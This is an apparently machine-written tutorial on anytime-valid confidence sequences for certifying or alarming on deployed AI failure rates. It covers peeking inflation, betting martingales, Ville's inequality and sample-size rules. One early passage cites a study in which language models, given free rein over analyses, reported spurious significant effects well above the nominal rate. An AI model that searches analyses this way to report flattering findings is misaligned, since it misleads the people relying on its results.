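# Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences for Tracking the Failure Rates of Deployed AI Systems

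## Why a failure rate watched continuously needs its own statistics

An anytime-valid confidence sequence is an interval estimate of an unknown quantity that an analyst recomputes as data arrive. Its error guarantee holds however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. Statisticians developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, mostly for experiments. It suits deployed AI systems because their outputs arrive in a stream with no natural end, and operators draw conclusions from the failure count throughout.

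An assistant answers a million requests a day, and its operator wants to know whether fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers fail. Each answer gets a score, z, which is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an answer fails. The operator sees the scores but never p itself. The threshold, ε, is the highest failure rate the operator will accept, which here is 0.0001, or an average of 100 failures a day. No finite number of scores can show with certainty whether p is above or below ε, so the operator also sets an error budget, α, which is the largest acceptable probability that the method ever reaches a false conclusion, usually 5%. For simplicity, we assume that someone scores every answer correctly and that p stays constant.

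### Defining a failure before counting

Before counting failures, the operator has to decide what counts as one, including whether to count a refusal to answer a harmless question or a correct answer with an invented citation. This definition can matter more than any statistical analysis that follows. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports an audit of the automatic success check in a benchmark for AI agents. Correcting the check lowered every agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed the order at the top.

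Choosing an analysis after seeing the data does subtler damage. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect. When a model could try out analyses for ten rounds on the complete data, it reported a significant effect in 9.6–12.5% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. When it had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the figure was 5.4–7.9%. These models were searching over statistical adjustments, but an operator who tries several definitions of failure on the same record and keeps the most flattering one runs the same risk. Medical trials have this problem too, because a cancer treatment can be judged on several outcomes. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) advised trial organisers to give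 one outcome priority and treat the rest as an informal check.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary interval

With the definition fixed, the textbook method is a 95% confidence interval. After n answers with k failures, the observed rate is k/n, which we can write as p̂, and the interval is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

If the first million answers contain 80 failures, the interval runs from about 62 to 98 per million. The whole interval is below 100, so the operator concludes that the assistant meets the threshold.

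If many operators with the same true failure rate each computed one 95% confidence interval, after a number of answers they had chosen beforehand, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. But real operators look every morning, and each look is another chance to be wrong. Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Rank Confidence Sequences* that someone who stops when the interval looks decisive tends to stop exactly when it is wrong. Scientists commonly check early too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

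Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) for three kinds of data, including binomial data, the kind an operator collects by counting failures. The middle column below gives the figures Pocock printed for equally spaced 5% tests on normally distributed data when there is no real difference. He noted that other kinds of data behave much the same. A 5% test rejects a value when the 95% interval excludes it, so the figures also give the chance that the interval misses the true value at one or more looks.

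| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding, data accumulating | Same, with fresh independent data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − α)^k, where k is the number of looks. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation for an AI monitoring package, uses this formula to explain the danger of peeking. The formula is correct when the operator tests each week's data as a separate batch. It overstates the danger when each look includes all the data so far, because today's total contains yesterday's, so the two intervals are usually wrong at the same time. Even so, our operator, checking every morning, has a 37% chance of at least one false interval in the first hundred days.

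To see why the middle column climbs to 100%, let Z be the gap between the observed and true rates, measured in standard errors. At any one moment, Z lies beyond ±1.96 with probability 5%. The correlation between Z after n answers and Z after a larger number m is √(n/m). After 1% more data, the correlation is 0.995, so the second look adds almost no new chance of crossing the limit. After a hundred times more data, it is 0.1, so Z is almost a fresh draw with its own 5% chance of lying beyond ±1.96. In an endless stream, the data can grow a hundredfold any number of times, so one of these draws eventually crosses the limit. The climb is slow because each nearly independent chance requires many times more data than the last. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact pace at which the largest excursions of Z grow, which is like √(2 ln ln n) and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

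Simulations of AI evaluation show the same inflation. Khosravi and Huo ranked six equally accurate models 200 times during an evaluation, using an ordinary method with a nominal error rate of 5%. In 30% to 51% of runs, the method produced at least one false statement about the ranking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 zeros and ones with an allowed error rate of 10%. An ordinary lower bound stayed within that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but soon exceeded it when they checked repeatedly.

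### Why dividing up the error budget is a poor repair

Splitting the 5% evenly among the looks, with 1% for each of five or 0.5% for each of ten, keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. It also makes each test stricter than necessary, because the looks share data. An unlucky first week, for example, is still in the total at the end of the second. Pocock calculated how strict each test has to be. The level is 1.58% per look for five looks, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for twenty, while an even split among twenty would allow only 0.25%. An earlier calculation by Klim McPherson in 1974 gave 1.07% for ten looks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

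The waste comes from tests sharing data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) describes a question-answering service whose operators keep replacing parts of it and test each new version on fresh data. If each of 100 independent tests has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 99.4%. Splitting the 5% evenly among the tests lowers that chance to 4.9%, just under the 5% allowed, so the even split wastes almost nothing here.

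Another drawback of Pocock's levels for a live service is that the number of looks must be fixed in advance. A deployed assistant has no set end date, and dividing α equally among unlimited looks would leave each with zero. The shares can instead shrink over time. If look number r receives 6α/(π²r²), the shares add up to exactly α however long the monitoring lasts. With daily looks and α at 5%, the first look gets 3%, the tenth 0.03%, and the look at the end of the first year about 2 in 10 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this schedule on batches of 25 observations, and the resulting bound was looser than a confidence sequence at every sample size. They also tried halving the share at each look, but that interval never narrows because the stricter levels widen it as fast as the new data shrink it. Under both schedules, the operator may look only at the scheduled times.

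### The guarantee of a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence avoids the bookkeeping by changing what the method guarantees. Let Cₙ be the interval after n answers. The ordinary guarantee is

$$\text{for each } n:\quad P(p \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the guarantee of a confidence sequence is

$$P(p \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The two guarantees differ in whether the 5% error limit applies to each sample size separately or to all sample sizes together. Under the ordinary guarantee, at most 5% of the courses the stream might take give a wrong interval at n = 1,000, and at most 5% do at n = 2,000. These need not be the same courses, so the share that gives a wrong interval at some point can keep growing as the stream continues. Under the second guarantee, at most 5% of courses ever give a wrong interval. In the rest, the interval is right at every sample size, including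 the one at which the operator stops. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that guaranteeing coverage of the true value at all times at once is equivalent to guaranteeing it at any stopping time, whatever the reason for stopping.

The price is width. In place of the constant 1.96, a confidence sequence needs a multiplier that grows with the data, fast enough to stay ahead of the excursions of Z. For data with a standard deviation of about 1, Howard and colleagues give a simple version:

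$$\text{observed mean} \pm 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\,\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

At α = 5%, this multiplier grows only from about 4.2 after ten thousand observations to 4.3 after a million. They recommend tighter versions for practical use, one of which stays at most twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold. Such intervals are built by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against a candidate value of p.

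For the operator with 80 failures in a million answers, doubling the width changes the conclusion. The interval now runs from about 45 to 115 per million, which includes the threshold of 100, so the operator has to keep counting.

### Certificate and alarm

If the whole interval lies below the threshold ε, the operator may certify that the failure rate is below ε, and if the whole interval lies above ε, the operator has grounds for an alarm. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples answers from a language model and stops as soon as the interval for the rate of violations lies entirely below or entirely above the threshold.

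A false certificate leads people to rely on a system that fails too often, and a false alarm leads the operator to withdraw or repair a system that was fine. A constant failure rate lies on one side of the threshold, so only one of these errors is possible in any given deployment, but the operator does not know which.

Researchers often guard against only one of two errors, a false alarm or a false certificate of safety. Podkopaev and Ramdas built an alarm that goes off once a lower bound on the live error rate exceeds an upper bound on the rate measured before deployment by more than a set tolerance. If the error rate has not risen by more than that tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most α. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves a bound on the probability of the opposite error, in which a language model's operator certifies a setting before it has become safe.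 In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) also studied certificates, for chains of AI agents. Their certificate was false in at most 4.71% of simulated cases for every permitted size of bet. Dubey and Huo use both a certificate and an alarm. They first certify an upper limit on a new version's error rate, then raise an alarm if live errors exceed that limit. Since a wrong certificate can cause a false alarm later, their bound on false alarms is the sum of two budgets, one for each step.

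The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the assistant meets its failure-rate threshold, ε. On the first morning, there is no alarm simply because there is hardly any data. An interval that contains ε does not show whether the failure rate is above or below it. To certify that the assistant meets the threshold, an operator needs the whole interval to lie below ε, which can take far more data than most people expect when failures are rare.

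### Where the method came from

The mathematics used to monitor these systems is decades old. In 1939 Jean Ville proved an inequality that limits a gambler's chance of ever growing rich in a fair game, and nearly all the later methods rely on it. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that stops as soon as there is enough evidence. Accounts differ on who first made a series of intervals valid at all times at once. Paulson's *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations* (1969) credits a chapter in Wald's book on sequential analysis, while Howard and colleagues trace the idea at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. By then statisticians had been warning against checking data repeatedly for decades. William Feller found researchers into extra-sensory perception doing it in 1940, and Francis Anscombe named the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

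According to Ramdas and colleagues, the remedy nevertheless remained a niche topic until around 2017. Interest then grew quickly after general methods appeared for testing hypotheses that cover many possible distributions at once. One early use was in online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a website and watch the results come in. Researchers later applied the methods to deployed models, and the alarm Podkopaev and Ramdas presented in 2021 was among the early examples. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which presents a monitor for credit-risk models, lists earlier work on tracking deployed models' error rates, fairness and calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes.

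## How betting against a claim gives evidence that holds at every look

Statisticians can build a confidence sequence from an imaginary game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a claim about the failure rate, placing a bet on each answer in turn. If the claim is true, the gambler has no expected profit, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false. As before, we assume that the failure rate, p, stays constant and that someone scores every answer correctly.

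### Betting for a certificate and for an alarm

To certify that p is below the threshold, ε, the operator needs evidence against the claim that p is ε or more. The gambler therefore bets that the next answer will succeed. When its score z arrives (0 for a success, 1 for a failure), the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

$$1+\lambda(\varepsilon - z), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

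The betting fraction, λ, sets how strongly the gambler bets. A success multiplies wealth by 1 + λε, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − ε). At the upper limit, λ = 1/(1 − ε), one failure reduces wealth to zero. A larger λ could make wealth negative, and the guarantee depends on wealth never falling below zero.

Suppose ε is 10% and λ is 0.5. Each success multiplies wealth by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. The operator may issue a certificate once wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error budget of 5%. That takes 62 straight successes, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. One failure cancels the gains from about 12 successes, so a record with a single early failure needs 74 successes instead of 62.

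An alarm needs evidence against the opposite claim, that p is at or below ε. Now the gambler bets on failure, and each score changes wealth by the factor

$$1+\lambda(z-\varepsilon), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ε at 10% and λ at 0.5, a failure multiplies wealth by 1.45 and a success multiplies it by 0.95. The gambler can bet much more strongly on this side. At λ = 5, a failure multiplies wealth by 5.5 and a success halves it, so if the first two answers are both failures, wealth reaches about 30 and sets off the alarm. For a system with a constant failure rate of 10% or less, the probability of two failures in the first two answers is at most 1%.

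### Why wealth seldom grows large when the claim is true

Each of these factors is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested claim is true. For the certificate, the expected factor is 1 + λ(ε − p), which is at most 1 when p is at least ε. In the example, it is exactly 1 if the system fails 10% of the time (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55) and 0.95 if the system fails 20% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the claim is false and the expected factor is 1.04.

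The gambler's wealth after n answers, Wₙ, is the product of the first n factors. If the claim is true, then

$$E[W_n \mid \text{the first } n-1 \text{ scores}] \le W_{n-1}.$$

Statisticians call such a sequence a nonnegative supermartingale, which means that the wealth never falls below zero and is not expected to grow. If the expected value stays constant, as it does here when p equals ε, the sequence is a martingale. The gambler may change λ from one answer to the next, as long as each choice depends only on earlier scores. A gambler who saw the next score before choosing λ could win every bet whether or not the claim was true, so the wealth would not be evidence against it.

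Because wealth grows by multiplication, evidence from separate periods is easy to combine. Suppose a pilot ends with a wealth of 4, and the operator extends it because the result looks promising. If the next month multiplies wealth by 5, the total is 20, and this evidence against the claim is as sound as if it came from a single planned run. Low wealth is not evidence that the claim is true, since the gambler may have bet badly.

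Ville's inequality turns the supermartingale property into a limit on error. If the claim is true and wealth starts at 1, then

$$P(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

To prove the limit, suppose the gambler stops betting when wealth reaches 1/α or after N answers, whichever comes first. Stopping means setting λ to zero from then on, which the rules permit, so the final wealth still has an expected value of at most 1. Let A be the probability that wealth reaches 1/α within N answers. If it does, the final wealth is at least 1/α, and otherwise it is at least 0, so the expected final wealth is at least A/α. It is also at most 1, so A is at most α. This is true for every N, so the limit also holds for an endless stream.

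The proof also shows why the guarantee would fail if the gambler could borrow. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and would almost surely reach any target, even in a fair game.

The argument does not depend on the number of looks, so the operator uses the same wealth threshold of 20 on the first day and on the thousandth. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) shows that the limit on error holds even at a moment chosen afterwards. Expected wealth, however, is at most 1 only at moments when the gambler could have decided to stop. It can be higher at the peak of the record, which nobody can identify until later. An operator who quotes the highest wealth so far as an e-value therefore overstates the evidence. A certificate issued when wealth reached 20 still stands if wealth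 later falls to 3, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that, when the claim is true, wealth ever reaches 20.

The answers also need not be independent. The certificate's proof requires only that, if the tested claim is true, each answer fails with probability at least ε given everything that came before. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows that the game stays fair even against an adversary who sees each bet before choosing the next observation's distribution, provided its expected value stays the same. A later section covers failure rates that change over time, which raise harder questions.

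### From single claims to a confidence sequence

To get an interval instead of a verdict on one threshold, imagine a separate gambler for every candidate failure rate m between 0 and 1, each betting against the claim that p equals m. Write Kₙ(m) for that gambler's wealth after n answers. The interval contains the candidates whose gamblers have not yet grown rich:

$$C_n=\{m : K_n(m) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

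The true failure rate is one of the candidates, and the gambler betting against it is playing a fair game. The interval misses the true rate only if that gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most α. The operator does not have to divide α among the infinitely many gamblers, because only one of them is betting against a true claim.

A gambler who bets against m does not know whether the true rate is higher or lower. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore split the starting money in two. One half goes on bets that the rate is above m and the other on bets that it is below:

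$$K_n^{\pm}(m)=\max\left\{\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(1+\lambda_i^+(z_i-m)\bigr),\ \tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(1-\lambda_i^-(z_i-m)\bigr)\right\}.$$

If m is wrong, one half of the money tends to shrink towards nothing while the other grows. Because the money is split between the two bets, the winning half has to grow by a factor of 40 to reach 20. With the recommended betting rules, the surviving candidates always form an unbroken interval, and a computer can find its ends by trying a fine grid of candidates.

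With probability at least 95%, all the intervals contain p simultaneously and therefore have a value in common. Ordinary 95% intervals lack this guarantee. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (Pace and Salvan, 2020) shows that, for normally distributed data with a known variance, some pair of ordinary intervals from the same stream will almost surely have no value in common if collection goes on long enough. An operator who published such intervals every month could eventually contradict an earlier one.

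If the failure rate is constant, the operator may also permanently rule out a candidate rate once the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 1/α, so the interval can only shrink. Howard and colleagues warn that the interval may then become empty, most likely because the rate has drifted.

### How much to bet

The guarantee against false conclusions holds for any permitted λ, even a poorly chosen one. The choice of λ affects how fast wealth grows when the tested claim is false.

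One option is to choose the bet that maximises expected wealth. If the threshold is 10% and the true failure rate is 2%, this is the largest bet allowed, λ = 1.11. Each success then multiplies wealth by 1.11, and 29 straight successes are enough for a certificate. But the first failure reduces wealth to zero, and no later success can restore it. The chance of 29 straight successes is 56%, so the other 44% of deployments never receive a certificate, even though the system's failure rate is a fifth of the threshold.

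A better aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, because a long series of multiplications adds up logarithms. The expected growth per answer is

$$g(\lambda)=(1-p)\ln(1+\lambda\varepsilon)+p\ln\bigl(1-\lambda(1-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

and it is largest at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\varepsilon-p}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Gamblers and investors know this rule as the Kelly criterion, and statisticians call the bet growth-rate optimal. At λ*, a success multiplies wealth by (1 − p)/(1 − ε) and a failure multiplies it by p/ε. Each factor is the probability of the outcome under the true rate divided by its probability under the threshold rate. Wealth is therefore a likelihood ratio, the quantity Wald used in his sequential test. The bet in the first example, λ = 0.5, is best for a true rate of 5.5%.

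The table below shows the effect of λ when the threshold is 10% and the true rate is 2%. The last column is ln 20 divided by the expected growth per answer, which is a rough estimate of how many answers a certificate takes.

| λ | Factor for a success | Factor for a failure | Answers needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 84 |
| 0.89 (the optimum) | 1.09 | 0.20 | 58 |
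| 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 295 |

Betting too much can prevent the certificate even when the system's true failure rate is well below the threshold. With λ = 1 and a true rate of 5.5%, for example, wealth typically shrinks by about 3.6% per answer. Betting too little only delays the certificate.

The best λ depends on p, which the gambler does not know and has to estimate from earlier scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend

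$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\,t\,\ln(t+1)}},$$

where σ̂²ₜ₋₁ is an estimate of the variance from the scores before answer t. The bets are larger when the scores vary little. They also shrink as data accumulate, because the candidates still in the interval lie ever closer to the true rate, and a smaller gap calls for a smaller bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also cap each bet at a half or three quarters of the permitted maximum. With a cap of a half, no single answer can take more than half the money in that bet.

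They describe seven further betting rules. One of them, the online Newton step, adjusts λ after each score in the direction that would have earned more on that score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) used this rule to test simplified versions of a small image classifier. Each trial made matching changes inside the original and the simplified network and counted a failure if their predictions then differed. For one simplified network, the test needed only 64 trials to certify that the two agree at least 90% of the time.

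In the worked example, Asiaee starts λ at zero and caps it at 0.5, so the bets take three trials to reach full strength. After that, each agreement multiplies wealth by 1.05, and an unbroken run reaches 20 at trial 64, the earliest that any record could earn the certificate under this rule. A higher cap would have allowed a faster certificate on the same run, but any disagreement would have caused a larger loss.

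### Other constructions and their widths

This adaptive form of betting is fairly recent. Statisticians have several other ways to build a confidence sequence, and the resulting sequences differ greatly in width when failures are rare.

The simplest takes an ordinary bound and spreads the error budget over all sample sizes. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of n observations between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With the shrinking shares from the previous section, αₙ = 6α/(π²n²), the interval is

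$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_n)}{2n}}.$$

Asiaee compared Hoeffding's bound with the betting method. The network that needed 64 trials with betting needed 1,141 with Hoeffding's bound, and would have needed 889 even with a perfect record. Certifying another simplified network at 95% agreement took 342 trials with betting and 9,849 with Hoeffding's bound.

Some of that waste comes from dividing the error budget among looks that share data, and the rest comes from using only the range of the scores. At a failure rate of p, a score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% but about 0.1 when p is 1%. Hoeffding's bound always allows for 0.5, so at a failure rate of 1% the interval is about five times wider than it has to be, and the operator needs about 25 times as much data to make up for it.

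Stitching deals with the first kind of waste. Howard and colleagues divide the stream into epochs, each for example twice as long as the one before. They give each epoch a share of the error budget, choose a single λ that suits the middle of the epoch, and join the resulting bounds into one smooth curve. For scores of 0 and 1, their simple formula from the previous section becomes

$$\hat p\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

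The epochs' shares must add up to no more than α. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* uses a stitched Hoeffding bound in which the share at answer n is α/log₂(2n). At the start of successive doubling epochs, this gives shares of α, α/2, α/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. Howard and colleagues' proof therefore does not cover that formula for an endless stream. Shares proportional to 1/k^1.4 for the kth epoch have a finite sum, so they can be scaled to add up to α.

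Stitching still adds up the error probabilities of epochs that share data, so its intervals are somewhat wider than necessary. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) keeps the stitching but replaces the inequality it relies on with a sharper one by Vidmantas Bentkus. In the paper's applications, this roughly halved the number of samples needed.

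Herbert Robbins took another approach around 1970. Instead of choosing one λ, the gambler divides the starting money among many bets, each of which would be the best one for a different true rate, and leaves every share to grow or shrink by itself. The total is an average of fair games and so is itself a fair game. Statisticians call this a mixture. For scores of 0 and 1, weights that follow a beta distribution give a convenient formula, the beta-binomial mixture. With equal weight on every possible failure rate, the interval after k failures in n answers contains each p for which

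$$\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{n+1}.$$

The left side is the probability of exactly k failures if the rate is p. If every rate were equally likely, every count from 0 to n would have probability 1/(n + 1). The rule therefore rejects p when the observed count is more than 20 times as probable under this equal mixture of rates as under p. Pace and Salvan describe the general version, which keeps each value whose likelihood is at least α times the mixture's. They note that the guarantee holds for any positive weights the analyst chooses in advance. Weights concentrated near the true rate make the interval narrower.

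Empirical-Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data. Howard and colleagues add up the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. Writing V for this sum, or for 1 if the sum is smaller, their 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm\frac{1.7\sqrt{V(\ln\ln(2V)+3.8)}+3.4\ln\ln(2V)+13}{n}.$$

When failures are rare, V is close to the number of failures, so the main term grows with the square root of that number, as it should. The remaining terms are needed because the variance is not known in advance.

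The next table applies these formulas to a record of 100 failures in 10,000 answers, with α at 5%.

| Construction | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, for one planned look | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Hoeffding's bound, budget spread over all n | 0% to 4.4% |
| Stitched bound using only the range | 0% to 3.1% |
| Stitched empirical-Bernstein bound | 0.42% to 1.58% |
| Beta-binomial mixture, equal weights | 0.63% to 1.48% |

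The two intervals that adapt to the variance are about two to three times as wide as the ordinary interval, and the two that do not are useless for most purposes at this failure rate. An adaptive betting interval has no single width to list here, because its bets depend on the order in which the failures arrived.

Howard and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated streams of 100,000 observations. At a failure rate of 50%, Hoeffding's bound did well and the empirical-Bernstein interval was only slightly wider. At 1%, Hoeffding's bound was far too wide, while the beta-binomial and empirical-Bernstein intervals were both narrow. They also tried a shortcut that puts the estimated variance into a formula for normally distributed data. At a rate of 1%, its intervals were so narrow that they excluded the true value more often than the error budget allowed.

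The beta-binomial mixture loses its advantage if scores can take more than two values, for example when a judge grades each answer between 0 and 1. The mixture allows for as much variance as the average score permits, but graded scores often vary less. In another of Howard and colleagues' simulations, with three possible values, only the empirical-Bernstein method gave tight intervals within the error budget. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that their betting intervals are narrower still. Betting did about as well as the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein methods on zeros and ones in equal proportion, and better on lopsided data with low variance.

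### Where the log-log term comes from

The term ln ln(2n) widens the stitched bound so that its guarantee holds at every n, and it comes from the epochs. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, the number of epochs grows like log₂ n, so a million answers fill only about 20. An epoch's share of the error budget shrinks with its number, and the squared width of a bound grows with the logarithm of one over its share. The squared width therefore grows with the logarithm of the epoch number, which itself grows with the logarithm of n. Spreading the budget over individual answers gives answer n a share proportional to 1/n², which produces a term of 2 ln n instead.

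The log-log term grows very slowly, from 2.3 at ten thousand answers to 3.1 at a billion. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that it reaches only about 5.2 at 10⁸⁰ observations, the number of atoms in the universe. No method can remove it entirely. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the law of the iterated logarithm rules out any confidence sequence whose width eventually shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n).

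Mixtures with smoothly spread weights, including the beta-binomial, have a term in ln n and so become wider than stitched bounds in the very long run. They can still be the better choice, because the limit on error probability covers the whole stream, and a bound that is tighter late in the stream must be looser early on. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that bounds with the log-log rate tend to be looser at the sample sizes people can reach.

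Howard and colleagues quantify the trade-off for a mixture with normal weights, which the analyst can tune to be tightest at a chosen sample size. At that size, its multiplier is about 3.0, compared with the ordinary 1.96, and with a hundred times more data it rises to about 3.6. If the chosen size is a few hundred observations, the simple stitched formula has a multiplier of more than 4 at both points. They found that a mixture tuned for 300 observations stayed tighter than the stitched bound over about three orders of magnitude in sample size. They consider that range enough for most experiments, since few online experiments run for more than a hundred times their minimum length.

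A deployed assistant can cover a wider range of sample sizes. At a million answers a day, it reaches a thousand answers in under two minutes and a billion in under three years, a range of six orders of magnitude. An operator who wants one confidence sequence for the whole period has more reason to care about the long-run rate than someone running a web experiment. An operator who mainly wants an early certificate should tune the sequence for the sample size at which it is likely to come.

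### What all the best methods have in common

All the constructions above rely on nonnegative martingales or supermartingales, even where the formulas do not show them. Ramdas and colleagues proved that every admissible confidence sequence must use nonnegative martingales, explicitly or implicitly. A confidence sequence is admissible if no other valid one has intervals that are never wider and sometimes narrower. An analyst can therefore match or improve on any other anytime-valid method by using martingales.

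Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that, for observations between 0 and 1 and a claim that their mean is m, every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is the wealth of a gambler who multiplies it by 1 + λ(z − m) after each observation z, for some rule that chooses λ from past data. Finding a better confidence sequence for a constant failure rate therefore means finding a better rule for choosing λ.

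The theorem does not determine which way of betting is best. A gambler who always sets λ to zero has a valid martingale, but their wealth stays at 1 and their interval never excludes any value. Even among sensible choices, none is best at every sample size. Howard and colleagues show that for a broad class of data, infinitely many mixture bounds reach the full allowed error probability, and each is tight at some sample sizes and loose at others. Tightening such a bound at every sample size would raise its chance of error.

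The theorem also applies only to methods that allow a look at any time. The levels Pocock calculated are valid only for a fixed number of planned looks, so they can give narrower intervals without contradicting the theorem. An operator who is certain to look only on ten planned dates, and to stop at the last one, may do better with Pocock's levels. Their guarantee no longer holds if someone checks the count between those dates and acts on it.

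## How many observations a rare failure demands

The lower the failure rate an operator will accept, the more answers a certificate requires. The number is inversely proportional to the threshold, ε, and also depends on how far below ε the true failure rate lies. In addition to the earlier assumptions, the calculations here assume that answers fail independently.

### When nothing fails

If p is ε or more, the probability that n answers in a row all succeed is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. An unbroken run of successes therefore justifies a certificate once this probability is no larger than the error budget, α:

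$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\alpha,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon}.$$

At α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so the operator needs about 3/ε answers without a failure to conclude that the failure rate p is below ε. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956, which an assistant that gives a million answers a day reaches in about 43 minutes. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) proves the rule and stresses that a run without failures, however long, supports only the claim that p is below some ε, never that p is zero.

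Tightening the error budget requires less additional data than lowering the target failure rate ε by the same factor. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The table lists about 3/ε failure-free uses for 95% confidence and 4.6/ε for 99%. Cutting the error budget from 5% to 1% therefore requires about 50% more data, while cutting ε to a fifth requires five times as much.

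An anytime-valid test can match the rule of three exactly, even though the rule looks like a plan with a fixed sample size. The gambler makes the largest permitted bet, λ = 1/(1 − ε), which stakes everything on there being no failures. Each success multiplies wealth by 1/(1 − ε), so after n successes wealth is 1/(1 − ε)ⁿ. Wealth reaches 1/α at the same n as under the rule of three, so the operator can check the results after every answer without needing more data.

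As before, the first failure permanently reduces this bet's wealth to zero. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of getting through 3/ε answers without a failure is about α^(q/ε). That chance is 74% if the failure rate is a tenth of the threshold and 22% if it is half the threshold. It is 9% for an assistant that fails 80 times per million answers against a threshold of 100 per million.

If an operator resets the counter after each failure and waits for a new run of 29,956 successes, a system that fails at exactly the threshold rate will eventually pass, because it has a 5% chance on each attempt. On average this takes 19/ε answers, which our assistant produces in less than five hours. Engineers who repair the system after a failure do have to start a new count, as Daniels and Tudor point out, because the old record describes different software. But if they want to limit the chance of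 ever issuing a false certificate, they also need to give each repaired version its own share of the allowed error probability.

### The price of tolerating failures

To survive a failure, the gambler has to bet less. The previous section showed that the best bet for a true rate of q multiplies wealth by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) after a success and by q/ε after a failure. The expected growth in the logarithm of wealth is then

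$$D(q\,\|\,\varepsilon)=q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from ε. It measures how much evidence an average answer from a system with failure rate q provides against the claim that the rate is ε. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The logarithm of wealth has to climb from 0 to ln(1/α), so the average number of answers before a certificate is about

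$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(q\,\|\,\varepsilon)}.$$

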